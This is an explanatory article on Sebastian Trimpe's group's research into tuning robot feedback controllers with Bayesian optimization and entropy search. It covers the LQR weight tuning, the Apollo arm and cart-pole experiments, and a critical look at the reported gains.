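# Sebastian Trimpe's research on tuning robot controllers with Bayesian optimization

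## Why is it hard to tune a robot's controller with few trials?

Sebastian Trimpe is an engineer who works on machine learning, control and robotics. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society's profile *Sebastian Trimpe*, he has headed the Institute for Data Science in Mechanical Engineering at RWTH Aachen University in Germany since May 2020 and is one of two executive directors of the university's AI Center. His work on robots that tune their own controllers began earlier, at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen and Stuttgart. In Cyber Valley's *Sebastian Trimpe appointed full professor at RWTH Aachen University*, he recalls arriving there in 2013. He finished his doctorate at ETH Zurich the same year. Alonso Marco joined him as a master's student and became first author of the main papers. Marco and Trimpe wrote the first of these in 2016 with Philipp Hennig,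 Jeannette Bohg and Stefan Schaal.

A feedback controller is a rule that computes a robot's next command from measurements of its current state. A humanoid robot runs many such controllers at once, at different levels and speeds, and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems cites the manual work of designing, testing and tuning them as the reason for the research. Automatically testing every combination of settings is impractical because one trial of a balancing controller takes a few minutes. Four adjustable numbers with ten settings each make 10,000 combinations, which would take about 35 days of nonstop balancing at five minutes a trial. Trials are also noisy, so the same controller scores a little differently each time, and some settings make the robot unstable. Trimpe's group wanted a good controller after a few dozen trials or fewer.

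### A pole and its controller

Take a pole hinged at the floor, with a motor in the hinge. Two numbers make up its state: the angle at which it leans and the speed at which that angle changes. A simple feedback controller multiplies each of them by a fixed number, called a gain, and adds the results:

u = Fx

Here x is the state, u is the command (the motor's torque) and F is the row of gains. In *A Self-Tuning LQR Approach Demonstrated on an Inverted Pendulum* (2014), Trimpe, Millane and colleagues simulated such a pole, with 5.3 kg at the end of a 0.65 m rod. Under their cost function, the best gains are −67.48 for the angle and −19.67 for the angular speed. If the pole is still and leans by 0.1 radians (about six degrees), gravity pulls it further over with a torque of 3.4 newton metres and the motor pushes back with 6.7. If the angle gain were halved, the motor would only cancel gravity,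 and the pole would never return upright. If the gains are too large, the motor reacts to every small fluctuation in the sensor readings.

To say which gains are best one needs a score. The usual one in this field is a quadratic cost, averaged over the time steps of a trial:

J = average of (xᵀQx + uᵀRu)

The weights Q set how much deviations from upright add to the cost, and R does the same for large commands. In the simulated pole, each time step adds 100 × angle² + 100 × angular speed² + torque². A lower cost means the pole stays steadier with less pushing. The cost J is the expected average over an infinitely long run, so a trial of a few minutes gives only a noisy estimate of it.

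If the robot followed a known linear model, nobody would need to tune anything. Such a model has the form

next x = Ax + Bu

where A describes how the state evolves on its own and B how a command changes it. For a linear model and a quadratic cost, the best feedback controller is the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, and a computer finds it without a single trial. Leaving random disturbances aside, the lowest total cost that still lies ahead of a robot in state x is xᵀPx, where the matrix P solves the Riccati equation:

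P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

The gains then follow directly:

F = −(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

An engineer can usually write down an approximate linear model of a robot from the masses and lengths of its parts. This is called the nominal model, and the controller that would be optimal if this model were exact is called the nominal controller.

On a real robot, the nominal controller is only a starting point. Gravity's pull on a pole grows with the sine of the angle, not the angle itself. The model's masses and lengths are slightly wrong, sensors add noise, and motors carry out commands imprecisely. In the simulation, Trimpe and his co-authors underestimated the pole's mass and length by 20 percent each. These errors made the motor seem almost twice as effective as it was, so the computed gains were too weak and the cost was about 30 percent above the optimum.

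### Tuning the weights and leaving the gains alone

One remedy is to improve the model from data and recompute the controller. Trimpe and colleagues instead kept the wrong model and changed the weights used in the LQR computation.

The method therefore keeps two sets of weights. The performance weights are the Q and R in the cost that scores every trial, and they never change. If they did, an optimizer could lower the score by shrinking them without changing the robot's behaviour. The design weights replace Q and R in the Riccati equation, and the optimizer can vary them. Each setting θ of the adjustable design weights yields a row of gains F(θ). The robot runs a trial with those gains, and the cost J(θ) is computed from the recorded motion using the performance weights. The first trial normally uses design weights equal to the performance weights, which gives the nominal controller.

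In the simulated pole, wrong weights completely made up for a wrong model. Raising the design weight on the angle from 100 to 2,061 and the one on angular speed from 100 to 284.5 gave gains of −67.48 and −19.67, the same as LQR computes from the true model. The authors warn that this will not always be possible.

Marco (2015) argues in his master's thesis, *Gaussian Process Optimization for Self-Tuning Control*, that computing the gains through LQR, instead of varying them directly, rules out bad candidates before the robot tries them. Every controller computed this way stabilizes the nominal model. Classical results that go back to Rudolf Kalman in 1964 also show that each stabilizing controller that meets a standard test of robustness results from some choice of weights. The search therefore excludes only controllers an engineer would reject anyway, provided the nominal model is roughly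 right.

Tuning weights instead of gains can also make the search smaller, depending on the robot. Marco, Hennig and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic LQR Tuning Based on Gaussian Process Global Optimization*, point out that engineers commonly use one weight per state variable and one per command, whereas F has a gain for every pairing of the two. A robot with 20 state variables and 10 commands would have 30 weights and 200 gains. A pole with four state variables and one command has five weights and four gains, so using weights does not by itself make the search smaller. For small systems, the reduction comes from fixing some weights or tying them together, which is easier to do sensibly than with gains because each weight has a plain meaning.

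In 2011, Roberts, Manchester and Tedrake tried LQR weights as parameters on a reaching task and judged them ineffective. They had left the weight matrices unrestricted, and Trimpe and his co-authors said their own approach differed by using a reduced set of weights.

An LQR controller that stabilizes the nominal model is not guaranteed to stabilize the real robot. Consider a system with a single state variable, whose deviation grows by 20 percent per step when left alone. One unit of command shifts the deviation by one unit, so the nominal model is next x = 1.2x + u. With both design weights at 1, LQR gives a gain of −0.79, and the deviation shrinks to 41 percent of its size at every step. With the state weight at 100, the gain is −1.19 and the deviation nearly vanishes in one step. If the real motor is twice as strong as in the model, the first controller still works, but the second overshoots,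 and the deviation flips sign and grows by 18 percent at every step. Marco and colleagues ran into such unstable controllers on their robot arm.

### The 2014 method and its limits

In 2014 Trimpe, Alexander Millane, Simon Doessegger and Raffaello D'Andrea used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, a method for minimizing a cost that can be measured when its gradient cannot. From the current θ, the algorithm draws a random direction in which each parameter moves either up or down by the same amount c. The robot runs one trial with θ shifted in that direction and one with θ shifted in the opposite direction. The difference between the two costs, divided by the distance between the two settings, gives a rough estimate of the gradient, and the algorithm then moves θ slightly in the direction that should lower the cost. The method's advantage is that each estimate needs only two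 trials, however many parameters there are. Because the estimates are rough, the group averaged two of them for each move, which took four trials.

Their test system was a pendulum that a swinging motor module keeps upright. It is a one-dimensional counterpart of the Balancing Cube, a sculpture that Trimpe and D'Andrea had built to stand on its corner. The pendulum's controller has five gains, but the group tuned only three design weights: one for the two angles, one for the two angular speeds and one for the command. After six moves, or 24 trials, the group ran ten fresh trials each of the new and nominal controllers, and the new controller's average cost was 19 percent lower.

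That is a real improvement, but it comes from one tuning run, and the 24 trials don't include those the group ran around the starting point before setting two step sizes by hand. The simulation gives a better idea of how the method behaves, because it covers 1,000 tuning runs of 80 trials each. Every run produced a better controller than the nominal one, and half came within 5 percent of the optimum. Allowing 1,000 trials per run instead of 80 brought the median only to within 3 percent.

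Trimpe and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses in their method. Its results depend critically on the step sizes, for which only rough guidelines exist. Each step also uses only the latest few costs and discards the rest, even though every trial takes minutes. Marco and colleagues later added that an algorithm that only moves toward lower cost stops at the nearest local minimum, even if there is a lower one elsewhere. At the end, the 2014 paper suggests using all the trials so far to estimate the entire cost function.

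### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, here over the ways cost might depend on the design weights. For any controller, tried or untried, it gives a predicted cost and a variance that measures how uncertain the prediction is.

What ties the predictions together is the covariance k(θ, θ′), which states how strongly the costs of two controllers should resemble each other. Marco and colleagues used a common form in which it falls off smoothly with the distance between the two settings. Before any trial, the prediction is a prior mean μ. After some trials with measured costs y, the prediction for a new setting θ* becomes

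mean = μ(θ*) + k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − μ)

variance = k(θ*, θ*) − k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k*

K holds the covariances among the controllers already tried, k* holds the covariances between each of them and the new controller, and σ² is the variance of the noise in a trial.

With a single trial, the matrices reduce to single numbers. Suppose the prior variance is 1 everywhere, the covariance between two controllers is 0.8, and the noise is negligible. The robot tries the first controller, and its cost is 1 below the prior mean. The prediction for the second controller, which the robot has not run, then shifts by 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8, and its variance drops from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. For a distant controller with a covariance of 0.1, the same trial would shift the prediction by only −0.1 and leave the variance at 0.99. Noise weakens the inference. With a noise variance of 0.25, the prediction for the second controller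 shifts by −0.64 and its variance drops to 0.49.

The method depends on the covariance being about right. Its hyperparameters, such as how quickly the cost varies with each weight and how noisy trials are, usually have to be estimated from the same few trials. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) warn that such estimates can be poor early on in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, a review from Trimpe's present group and two co-authors elsewhere. The common remedy is to start from a reasonable guess and correct it using the data, so an engineer still has to supply some prior judgement, although of a different kind from choosing step sizes.

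### Choosing the next trial

Bayesian optimization uses these predictions to pick trials. The robot first runs a few controllers. A computer fits the Gaussian process to all the costs so far, then looks for the setting with the highest value of an acquisition function, a formula that scores how useful a candidate trial would be. The robot runs that trial, the computer adds the new cost to the data, and the cycle repeats until the trial budget is used up. The computer then returns the best controller according to the model.

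A good acquisition function balances trying controllers that look promising against trying those about which little is known. One of the simplest scores each controller by its predicted cost minus β standard deviations and picks the lowest score. In the example above, the second controller has a prediction of −0.8 relative to the prior mean and a standard deviation of 0.6. A controller far from any trial has a prediction of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With β = 1 they score −1.4 and −1, so the robot tries the second controller, but with β = 3 they score −2.6 and −3, so it tries the one far from any trial. Trimpe's group chose a more elaborate rule, entropy search, which picks the trial expected to give the most information about which controller has the lowest cost.

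This computation takes far longer than a gradient step, a few seconds per decision for entropy search, but that hardly matters when a trial lasts several minutes. Tens of trials can be enough as much because of the controller as because of the statistics. Stenger and colleagues make this point in a comparison with deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network has to learn the whole behaviour and typically needs millions of interactions. A structure such as LQR already handles the robot's moment-to-moment dynamics, so only a few fixed numbers need tuning, usually fewer than ten. However, tuning cannot take the robot beyond what the structure allows.

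### From walking robots to feedback controllers

Bayesian optimization is much older than its use on robots. Harold Kushner proposed an early version in 1964, and Jonas Močkus proposed the widely used "expected improvement" rule ten years later. The first use on robot hardware that Stenger and colleagues found is from 2007. In *Automatic Gait Optimization with Gaussian Process Regression*, Lizotte, Wang and colleagues tuned the walk of a Sony AIBO, a four-legged toy robot. They adjusted 15 parameters of the leg motion and reached 0.285 metres per second after about 120 trials, or two hours of robot time. Under the same conditions, a hill-climbing method reached 0.248 after 321 trials. It estimated gradients from random perturbations, much as Trimpe's group would in 2014. With so few runs the exact gap means little, but Lizotte and colleagues had identified the same faults in local search,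 which gets stuck, discards old trials and doesn't model noise.

For some years walking remained the main application. Gait parameters mostly shape a pattern of leg movement, whereas the gains of a balancing controller act on every measurement, hundreds of times a second, and determine whether the robot is stable. Two papers on this kind of tuning appeared in 2016. One was by Marco and colleagues, and in the other, Felix Berkenkamp, Angela Schoellig and Andreas Krause tuned a quadrotor with safe Bayesian optimization, which tries to keep every trial within safety limits. Marco and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, these were the first papers to report tuning continuous state-feedback controllers directly with Bayesian optimization on a real robot. The 2026 review gives the same history, though Trimpe and Schoellig co-wrote it. Before 2016, nobody had used entropy search, which Hennig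 and Christian Schuler published in 2012, to tune a controller on a physical robot.

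## How did a robot arm tune its own balancing controller?

An engineer wants the controller with the lowest cost, so entropy search uses the Gaussian process to calculate how likely each setting θ of the design weights is to be the best. This probability, p_min(θ), is the chance that no other setting in the allowed range has a lower cost. To estimate it, a computer could draw 1,000 cost functions at random from the Gaussian process and count how often each setting has the lowest cost. A setting with a low predicted cost usually has a high count. An untried setting with a mediocre prediction can also have a high count, because its cost is very uncertain and some of the drawn functions have their minimum there.

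Marco and colleagues used entropy search in the usual Bayesian optimization loop, starting from the nominal controller. After each trial, the computer refits the Gaussian process, re-estimates the hyperparameters and computes p_min. It then predicts how much information a trial of each candidate setting would give about the location of the minimum, and the robot runs the candidate with the largest expected gain. At the end, the algorithm returns the setting with the highest p_min as its "best guess", which the robot may not have tried.

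### Measuring what a trial would reveal

Choosing trials this way requires a measure of information. Entropy measures how widely a set of probabilities p is spread, and in bits it equals −Σ p log₂ p. If there are only four candidates, each equally likely to be the best, the entropy is 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single out one of them. If a trial then raises one candidate's probability to 0.7 and lowers the others to 0.1 each, the entropy falls to about 1.36 bits, so the trial has provided about 0.64 bits of information.

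Nobody knows the outcome of a trial in advance, so the algorithm averages the gain over the possible outcomes. Suppose a trial of A has a one in four chance of a low cost, which would lead to the probabilities above. Otherwise, A's probability drops to 0.1 and the other three rise to 0.3 each. The entropy is then 1.90 bits, so the gain is only 0.10 bits. The expected gain from trying A is ¼ × 0.64 + ¾ × 0.10, or about 0.24 bits.

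Now suppose that B and C have similar design weights, so their costs tend to be high or low together. A trial of B has an even chance of a low cost, which would put B and C at 0.4 each and A and D at 0.1 each. A high cost would reverse those probabilities. Either way, the entropy falls to 1.72 bits, a gain of 0.28. Entropy search would therefore test B, even though a trial of A might produce a clear favourite and a trial of B would leave two candidates tied.

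Design weights can take infinitely many values, so p_min cannot be calculated exactly. Hennig and Schuler (2011), in *Entropy Search for Information-Efficient Global Optimization*, compute it at a finite set of settings, placed more densely where the minimum is likely to lie, and replace the random draws with a faster approximation. They also choose each trial as if it were the last, because planning the whole sequence would take exponentially more computation.

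### Why not simply try the most promising controller?

The best-known alternative, expected improvement, scores a candidate by how far its cost is likely to fall below the lowest cost so far, and it counts any worse result as zero. If η is the lowest cost so far, and the Gaussian process predicts a cost of μ with standard deviation σ, the score is

EI = (η − μ)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (η − μ)/σ

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the corresponding cumulative probability. With η = 1, a controller with a predicted cost of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 0.108. A controller with a predicted cost of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 0.115 and gets the trial. So expected improvement explores as well. But it values a trial only for its own result and ignores what the trial would reveal about other controllers, which was the whole reason for choosing B above.

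If a walking robot improves its gait while it is in use, every trial has to go reasonably well, and Marco and colleagues consider rules like expected improvement right for such cases. They compare their own case to building prototypes, where bad trials matter less because only the final controller will be used. A bad trial takes two minutes, the group can stop the arm at a safety limit, and the result may still rule out a large part of the range. This argument would not hold for a robot that a single bad trial could break.

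### The experiments on Apollo

Apollo is a humanoid robot at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. For these experiments, one of its seven-joint arms held a handle with a pole hinged to it, and the controller kept the pole upright by accelerating the hand back and forth along a line. The state consisted of the pole's angle and angular speed and the hand's position and speed. A motion-capture system tracked the pole 200 times a second, and sensors in the arm's joints gave the hand's position 1,000 times a second. Marco, Hennig and colleagues had published early results from the same arm in *Automatic LQR Tuning Based on Gaussian Process Optimization* (2015).

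Each trial lasted two minutes, and the group left the first 30 seconds out of the cost so that the starting position would not affect it. The group wanted quiet motion, so it set the performance weights to 100 for the pole's angular speed and 200 for the hand's speed, but only 1 for the pole's angle and 10 for the hand's position. The performance weight on the command was 10, and the design weight on the command was also fixed at 10 throughout. Fixing that design weight excludes no controllers in principle, because multiplying all five design weights by the same factor leaves the LQR gains unchanged.

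In the first search, Apollo balanced a short pole, and the nominal model was the best linear model the group had. The algorithm varied only the design weights on the two speeds, each between 0.5 and 500. It started from five trials, one with the nominal controller and one at each corner of the range, and then chose 20 more. The group ran the nominal controller and the final best guess five times each. The average cost fell from 1.12 to 0.76, a reported reduction of 31.9 percent. The standard deviations were 0.11 and 0.058, so the improvement was much larger than the variation between trials. The 25 trials in the search took 50 minutes of balancing.

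For the second search, the group used a pole about twice as long but kept the model of the short one. The nominal controller was now unstable. After 20 trials, the algorithm found a stable controller with an average cost of 0.059. A third search used the same long pole and wrong model but varied the design weights on all four state variables. The controller it estimated to be best after 46 trials had an average cost of 0.040, about a third lower than in the second search. Four further trials brought no improvement.

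The costs for the two poles aren't comparable because a long pole tips over more slowly than a short one. The lower cost in the search with the wrong model (0.059 against 0.76) therefore doesn't mean that search went better. The second and third searches used the same pole, but the third had more than twice as many trials, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the extra weights from that of the extra trials. All three searches also ended with one design weight at the lowest value allowed, so there may be a better controller just outside the range.

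The trial counts don't include all of the work. Before the first search, the group ran a few preliminary trials to learn about the hyperparameters and spent some effort choosing them and the ranges of the weights. It started the third search without such preparation and had to restart it twice to adjust the hyperparameters and the fixed cost assigned to crashes (trials stopped early because the robot became unstable or exceeded a limit). Each result also comes from a single tuning run. The five repeated trials show that the final controller is better than the first one, but they don't measure how often a new search would find one as good. In the group's 2017 experiments, entropy search sometimes failed.

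Marco and colleagues did not try any other optimizer on Apollo. They expected entropy search to find good controllers in fewer trials than the alternatives, but they left testing this on real robots to future work. They also conceded that a grid search or an engineer could presumably have solved the two-weight problem. The four-weight experiment is more impressive, because four weights are already difficult for a person to tune and the search began with a controller that could not balance the pole at all and a model in which the pole was roughly half its correct length.

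### Building LQR into the Gaussian process

One way to need fewer trials is to start with better assumptions. On Apollo the group used the squared exponential covariance, or kernel, which assumes that the cost varies about equally fast everywhere. Marco, Hennig and colleagues (2017), in *On the Design of LQR Kernels for Efficient Controller Learning*, showed that this fits LQR problems badly. For a system with one state variable, next x = ax + bu plus a random disturbance of variance v, a stabilizing gain f has the cost

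J = v(q + rf²) / (1 − (a + bf)²)

where q and r are the performance weights. With a = 0.9 and all the other constants equal to 1, the cost stays between about 1.5 and 1.7 for gains from −0.8 to −0.3. At a gain of −1.6 it is already 7, and towards −1.9, where the system becomes unstable, it grows without limit. No single rate of variation suits both the flat middle and the steep edge.

The group's remedy was to put this formula into the kernel. If φ(f) is the cost that the formula gives for the nominal model, the simplest LQR kernel is

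k(f, f′) = σ²φ(f)φ(f′)

which assumes that the true cost curve has the shape of φ and that only its height is unknown. One trial then fixes the whole curve, and if the model is wrong, the whole curve is wrong. A second version fits a and b to the trials as hyperparameters. A third averages over all values of a and b that an engineer considers possible. For nonlinear systems, the paper suggests adding an ordinary squared exponential kernel to absorb what the linear model misses.

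In 1,000 simulations with randomly drawn linear systems and two random trials each, the average prediction error was 2.49 with the squared exponential kernel and 1.02 with the simplest LQR kernel. After ten trials, the version that fits a and b had a much lower error, 0.20 against 1.13. However, these averages leave out the worst failures. With two trials, the version that fits a and b failed in about three quarters of the simulations, because two data points are too few to estimate its hyperparameters.

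The effect on tuning was smaller. On a nonlinear system, averaged over 100 runs, the predicted minimum after two trials was off by 1.34 with the standard kernel and by about 0.3 with each of the LQR kernels. By the fourth trial the standard kernel was nearly as accurate, with an error of 0.35. The LQR kernels therefore saved about two trials on a problem with a single gain. The saving might be larger with more gains, where there is more to learn, but the paper derives its kernels only for one state variable and includes no hardware experiments. It also chooses the trials using expected improvement, so its results support the use of prior knowledge but don't test entropy search.

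### A throttle valve and an engineer

A project with IAV, an automotive engineering company, compared Bayesian optimization with a human expert. In *Data-efficient Auto-tuning with Bayesian Optimization*, Neumann-Brosig, Marco and colleagues (2018) tuned the controller of a throttle valve, the plate that regulates how much air flows into an engine. Friction and a pair of springs of different stiffness make the valve hard to model. The controller treats everything the model misses as one disturbance, which it continuously estimates and cancels. Two of the controller's four adjustable numbers describe an approximate linear model, one sets how fast the controller estimates the disturbance, and one sets how fast the valve should respond.

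Each algorithm had ten trials. In the first test, a controller's score was the sum of the time the valve took to remove 90 percent of an error and the amount by which it overshot, so lower scores were better. A domain expert's controller scored 0.174, the one from entropy search 0.141 and the one from expected improvement 0.144. Entropy search cut the response time from 67 to 53 milliseconds and reduced the overshoot.

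The second test used a more theoretical cost function, built from standard measures of robustness and speed. Entropy search again had the lowest score, 1.402 against 1.498 for the expert and 1.417 for expected improvement. But its controller overshot three times as far as the expert's and took longer to recover from a disturbance, 155 milliseconds compared with 122. The cost function limited overshoot only loosely, which allowed the optimizer to reach a low score despite the larger overshoot. The expert's response times and overshoot are identical in both tests, which suggests that both used the same hand-tuned controller, whereas the algorithms tuned a new one for each cost function.

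Entropy search took 20 measurements in total, because Neumann-Brosig and colleagues needed ten additional ones to set its hyperparameters. Expected improvement estimated its hyperparameters during tuning and needed ten measurements. Tuning took about an hour or less for each cost function, including validation, while the engineer had spent significantly longer just on measurements to identify the system. This is useful evidence that the approach saves time in industrial practice, but it is little evidence about which algorithm is better, and the paper disclaims any such comparison. The group repeated some runs without finding problems, but the results depended notably on the hyperparameters and the kernel, and the paper reports only the kernels that had worked best.

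### Two hundred tuning runs for a microrobot

Single runs on hardware aren't enough to rank optimizers. von Rohr, Trimpe and colleagues (2018) partly solved this problem in *Gait learning for soft microrobots controlled by light fields*. Their robots are soft cylinders less than a millimetre long that deform under light, and moving stripes of laser light make them crawl. The robots are made by hand, so each one differs, and the material slowly degrades. The group tuned the spacing of the stripes and the share of each stripe that is lit. The gait uses no feedback, but the optimization problem is the same.

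The group measured 56 gaits on one microrobot and interpolated between them. It then generated 200 cost functions that resembled the real one by redrawing the measurement noise, and ran each version of Bayesian optimization for 20 simulated trials on each function. The table gives the median percentage shortfall from the best possible cost for versions with fixed hyperparameters and the same assumed variance.

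| Kernel | Expected improvement | Entropy search |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 11.8 | 11.7 |
| Rational quadratic | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Matérn 3/2 | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| Matérn 5/2 | 3.5 | 7.9 |

Entropy search has no clear advantage in any row. The choice of kernel made a larger difference, and the squared exponential kernel used on Apollo did worst. The Matérn kernels assume a less smooth cost function, which is more realistic for most physical systems. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the group tried learning the hyperparameters during the search with expected improvement but not with entropy search. Still, for the physical robot, von Rohr and colleagues chose expected improvement, with a kernel that sums two Matérn kernels.

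They then ran one search of 20 trials on a new microrobot and found gaits that roughly doubled its speed. The best gait known from earlier robots moved it at 1.01 percent of its body length per second. The gait that scored best in the trials reached 2.17 percent, an increase of 115 percent, and the gait that the model predicted to be best reached 1.93 percent, an increase of 92 percent. Those two gaits were almost identical, with stripe spacings of 381 and 376 micrometres, so the difference in speed is probably mostly noise.

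### The evidence a decade later

By 2026 many other groups had used Bayesian optimization on real machines. For a review, Stenger and colleagues searched the leading robotics and control journals and conferences for work published up to 2025 in which every trial ran on hardware, and added papers they knew of from elsewhere. They found 110 papers in total. Of these, 28 deal with walking and other locomotion, and 26 with laboratory demonstrators such as pendulums and quadrotors. Others deal with prostheses, particle accelerators and wind farms. Just over half (57) use the basic method without extensions, and the great majority tune fewer than ten parameters. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey of the wider field, gives a somewhat higher usual range, from a few parameters to several tens.

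These numbers show that the method is practical for small problems, but not that it needs fewer trials than its competitors, because most of the papers are individual case studies. In direct comparisons, mostly in simulation, Bayesian optimization has usually beaten evolutionary and similar searches, but the review also lists two simpler model-based methods that have matched it. According to the review, rigorous comparisons are scarce and the evidence on acquisition functions is inconclusive.

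Trimpe's group has moved on from the original entropy search. For noisy problems with few parameters, the review recommends max-value entropy search, which chooses trials to learn how low the minimum is instead of where it lies and needs much less computation. For spaces too large to search completely, the method in *Local Entropy Search over Descent Sequences for Bayesian Optimization* (Stenger, Lindicke and colleagues, 2025) chooses trials to learn only about the minimum that a downhill search would reach from a given starting point. This is partly a return to the local search of 2014, but with a model that keeps every past trial.

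The review also includes a small benchmark. In a simulation, the optimizers tuned the four gains of a controller for a pole on a moving cart. Each had 40 trials, and the group repeated every search with 20 different random seeds. The median final cost was 4,310 for a recent form of expected improvement, 4,321 for max-value entropy search and 4,357 for the rule that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the predicted cost. These three did not differ significantly. Space-filling sampling, which spreads its trials evenly over the range without using earlier results, ended at 4,647. That was only about 8 percent higher than the best of the three, but the difference was statistically significant.

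## When should a robot run a simulation instead of a physical trial?

Engineers usually have a simulator of a robot, often as a by-product of designing it. In the searches on Apollo, the optimizer learned only from physical trials. *Virtual vs. Real* (Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2017) added the simulator as a second source of data. At each step, its method, multi-fidelity entropy search, chooses which design weights to test and whether to test them in simulation or on the robot. "Fidelity" means how accurately a source reflects the real robot.

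### Real cost as simulated cost plus an error

The method treats the real cost of a controller as the sum of two unknown functions:

J(θ) = J_sim(θ) + J_err(θ)

J_sim is the cost in simulation and J_err is the simulator's error. Each function has its own Gaussian process, and one kernel combines them:

k = k_sim(θ, θ′) + δδ′ k_err(θ, θ′)

The variable δ is 1 for a physical trial and 0 for a simulation, so the product δδ′ is 1 only when both tests are physical. Both parts of the kernel relate the costs of two physical trials. If either test is a simulation, the second part is zero and only k_sim relates their costs. A simulation therefore provides information about J_sim but none about J_err, however often it is repeated.

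How much a simulation helps depends on how the prior variance of the real cost divides between the simulated cost and the simulation's error. In their experiment, Marco and colleagues set the variance to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ for the simulated cost and 3.84 × 10⁻⁴ for the error, which makes 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ for the real cost. A practically noise-free simulation removes only the simulated cost's share at the point tested, which is 4 percent of the total, so the standard deviation of the predicted real cost falls only from 0.0200 to 0.0196. Alonso Marco's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Optimization in Robot Learning* (published as Marco-Valle, 2020), gives the same two values, but the chapter reprints most of the paper, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

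The 4 percent understates what simulations did in practice, because a simulation also shifts the predicted real cost. Before any data, the model predicted a cost of 0.04 for every simulation and 0.06 for every real trial. If a controller scores 0.015 in simulation, its predicted real cost drops by the same 0.025, from 0.06 to 0.035. According to the variances printed in the paper, a simulated cost that low should almost never occur, since it is more than six standard deviations below the prior mean. Yet simulated costs were systematically lower than real ones, and the best controller in the run the paper describes had a real cost of 0.0194. Good controllers must therefore have had simulated costs far below the model's predictions, and the method probably undervalued simulations when it chose its tests.

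### Information per second

With two sources, ordinary entropy search would always choose the robot, because a physical trial measures the real cost directly. Marco and colleagues therefore divide the expected information gain by the effort t of the test:

choose the θ and the source i with the largest E[ΔH_i(θ)] / t_i

Here ΔH is the information gained, and i is either the simulator or the robot. Effort can be time, money or wear. In the experiment it was time, with 1 second for a simulation and 30 seconds for a physical trial.

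Suppose the best physical trial would yield 0.6 bits of information in 30 seconds, or 0.02 bits per second. A simulation that yields 0.03 bits in one second is a better use of time, although the trial would reveal twenty times as much. After several simulations of similar controllers, the next one might yield only 0.01 bits, so the robot runs a trial instead. The trial may point to a part of the range that the computer has hardly simulated, which can make simulations worthwhile again.

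The usual alternative to multi-fidelity entropy search is to train in simulation first and then continue from the result on the robot. Someone has to decide in advance when to switch, and the simulator is not used afterwards. In the run that the paper describes, multi-fidelity entropy search switched back and forth, running nine simulations, one physical trial, three more simulations and a second physical trial before it stopped.

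### The cart-pole experiment

The group used a commercial cart that moves along a track to balance a hinged pole, and its manufacturer supplied a nonlinear simulator. They varied two design weights, one on the cart's position (from 0.001 to 100) and one on the command (from 0.00001 to 0.1). In the run described above, the final controller had a position weight of 1.6, close to the nominal value of 1. Its command weight was about an eighth of the nominal one, which favours stronger motor commands.

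The group ran the new method and ordinary entropy search ten times each. The table gives averages per run. Total effort counts 30 seconds for each physical trial and 1 second for each simulation.

| | Multi-fidelity entropy search | Entropy search |
|---|---|---|
| Physical trials | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Simulations | 11.9 | 0 |
| Total effort | 93 s | 105 s |
| Runs ending with a stabilizing controller | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

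The reported 22.86 percent reduction in physical trials amounts to eight fewer trials over ten runs, or four minutes less on the robot. Total effort fell by only about 11 percent, not counting the time the computer needs to choose each test. The new method reduced wear on the robot but probably saved no time. It made about 11 more choices per run, so the saving in total time disappears if each choice takes longer than about 1.1 seconds, as it usually does with entropy search.

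The difference in reliability matters more. Simulations showed which regions contained unstable controllers before the robot tried any of them, and all ten runs that used simulation ended with a controller that kept the pole up. The other method failed in four of its ten runs. With only 20 runs in total, this difference could be due to chance. If both methods were equally likely to fail, all four failures would fall on the same method about 9 percent of the time.

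Marco and colleagues also report that their method found controllers that were "33.23% better, on average", but they don't make clear whether the comparison is with the nominal controller or with the controllers from entropy search. The thesis repeats the wording. If the comparison is with entropy search, the fixed cost of 0.06 for an unstable controller could account for the whole difference. Suppose every successful run of either method ended at a cost of 0.0267. Entropy search, with four failures in ten runs, would average 0.6 × 0.0267 + 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.040, and the new method would come out 33 percent better even if its stabilizing controllers were no better. With a penalty of 0.1, it would come out 52 percent better on the same runs. For such skewed results, Stenger and colleagues recommend the median. Here the median would be the cost of a working controller for both methods, and the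 failures could be counted separately.

### Why did entropy search stop so early?

On Apollo, entropy search had 20 trials or more. On the cart-pole it stopped after an average of 3.5 trials, because the group ended a run once the predicted cost of the best guess had stayed within about 0.005 over the last three steps and its standard deviation was below about 0.01. Simulations alone leave a standard deviation of at least 0.0196, so the new method always needed at least one physical trial near its final choice.

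For entropy search, the same rule could end a run too soon. The model predicted a real cost of 0.06 for every untried controller, which is also the penalty for an unstable one. A failed first trial therefore leaves every prediction at 0.06, and after three failures the best guess still has that predicted cost. This can trigger the rule even though the search hasn't settled. It may explain some of the four failed runs, though the paper doesn't analyse them. A larger fixed number of trials for each method would have shown whether entropy search needs more trials or just stopped too early.

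The trial counts also exclude the initial experiments the group used to choose the hyperparameters and penalties, and the paper doesn't give the number of these experiments. The runs averaged 2.7 and 3.5 trials, so even a few extra experiments would outweigh the saving for an engineer who tunes a robot once.

### Does a wrong effort value matter?

Marco and colleagues argue that the effort values need no tuning, because if an engineer sets the simulator's effort too high, the robot may run more trials than necessary but the search still finds the best controller. This can only hold if the search continues for long enough. A very high value turns the method into ordinary entropy search, which failed in four of ten runs in their own experiment.

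If the time assigned to a simulation is too low, the computer runs too many simulations. At 0.1 seconds instead of 1, a simulation needs to yield only 0.002 bits to be chosen over the 0.6-bit trial. But each further simulation provides less information, so eventually a physical trial provides more information per second at almost any ratio of simulation time to trial time. The claim is more convincing in this case, provided the model leaves enough uncertainty about the simulator's error.

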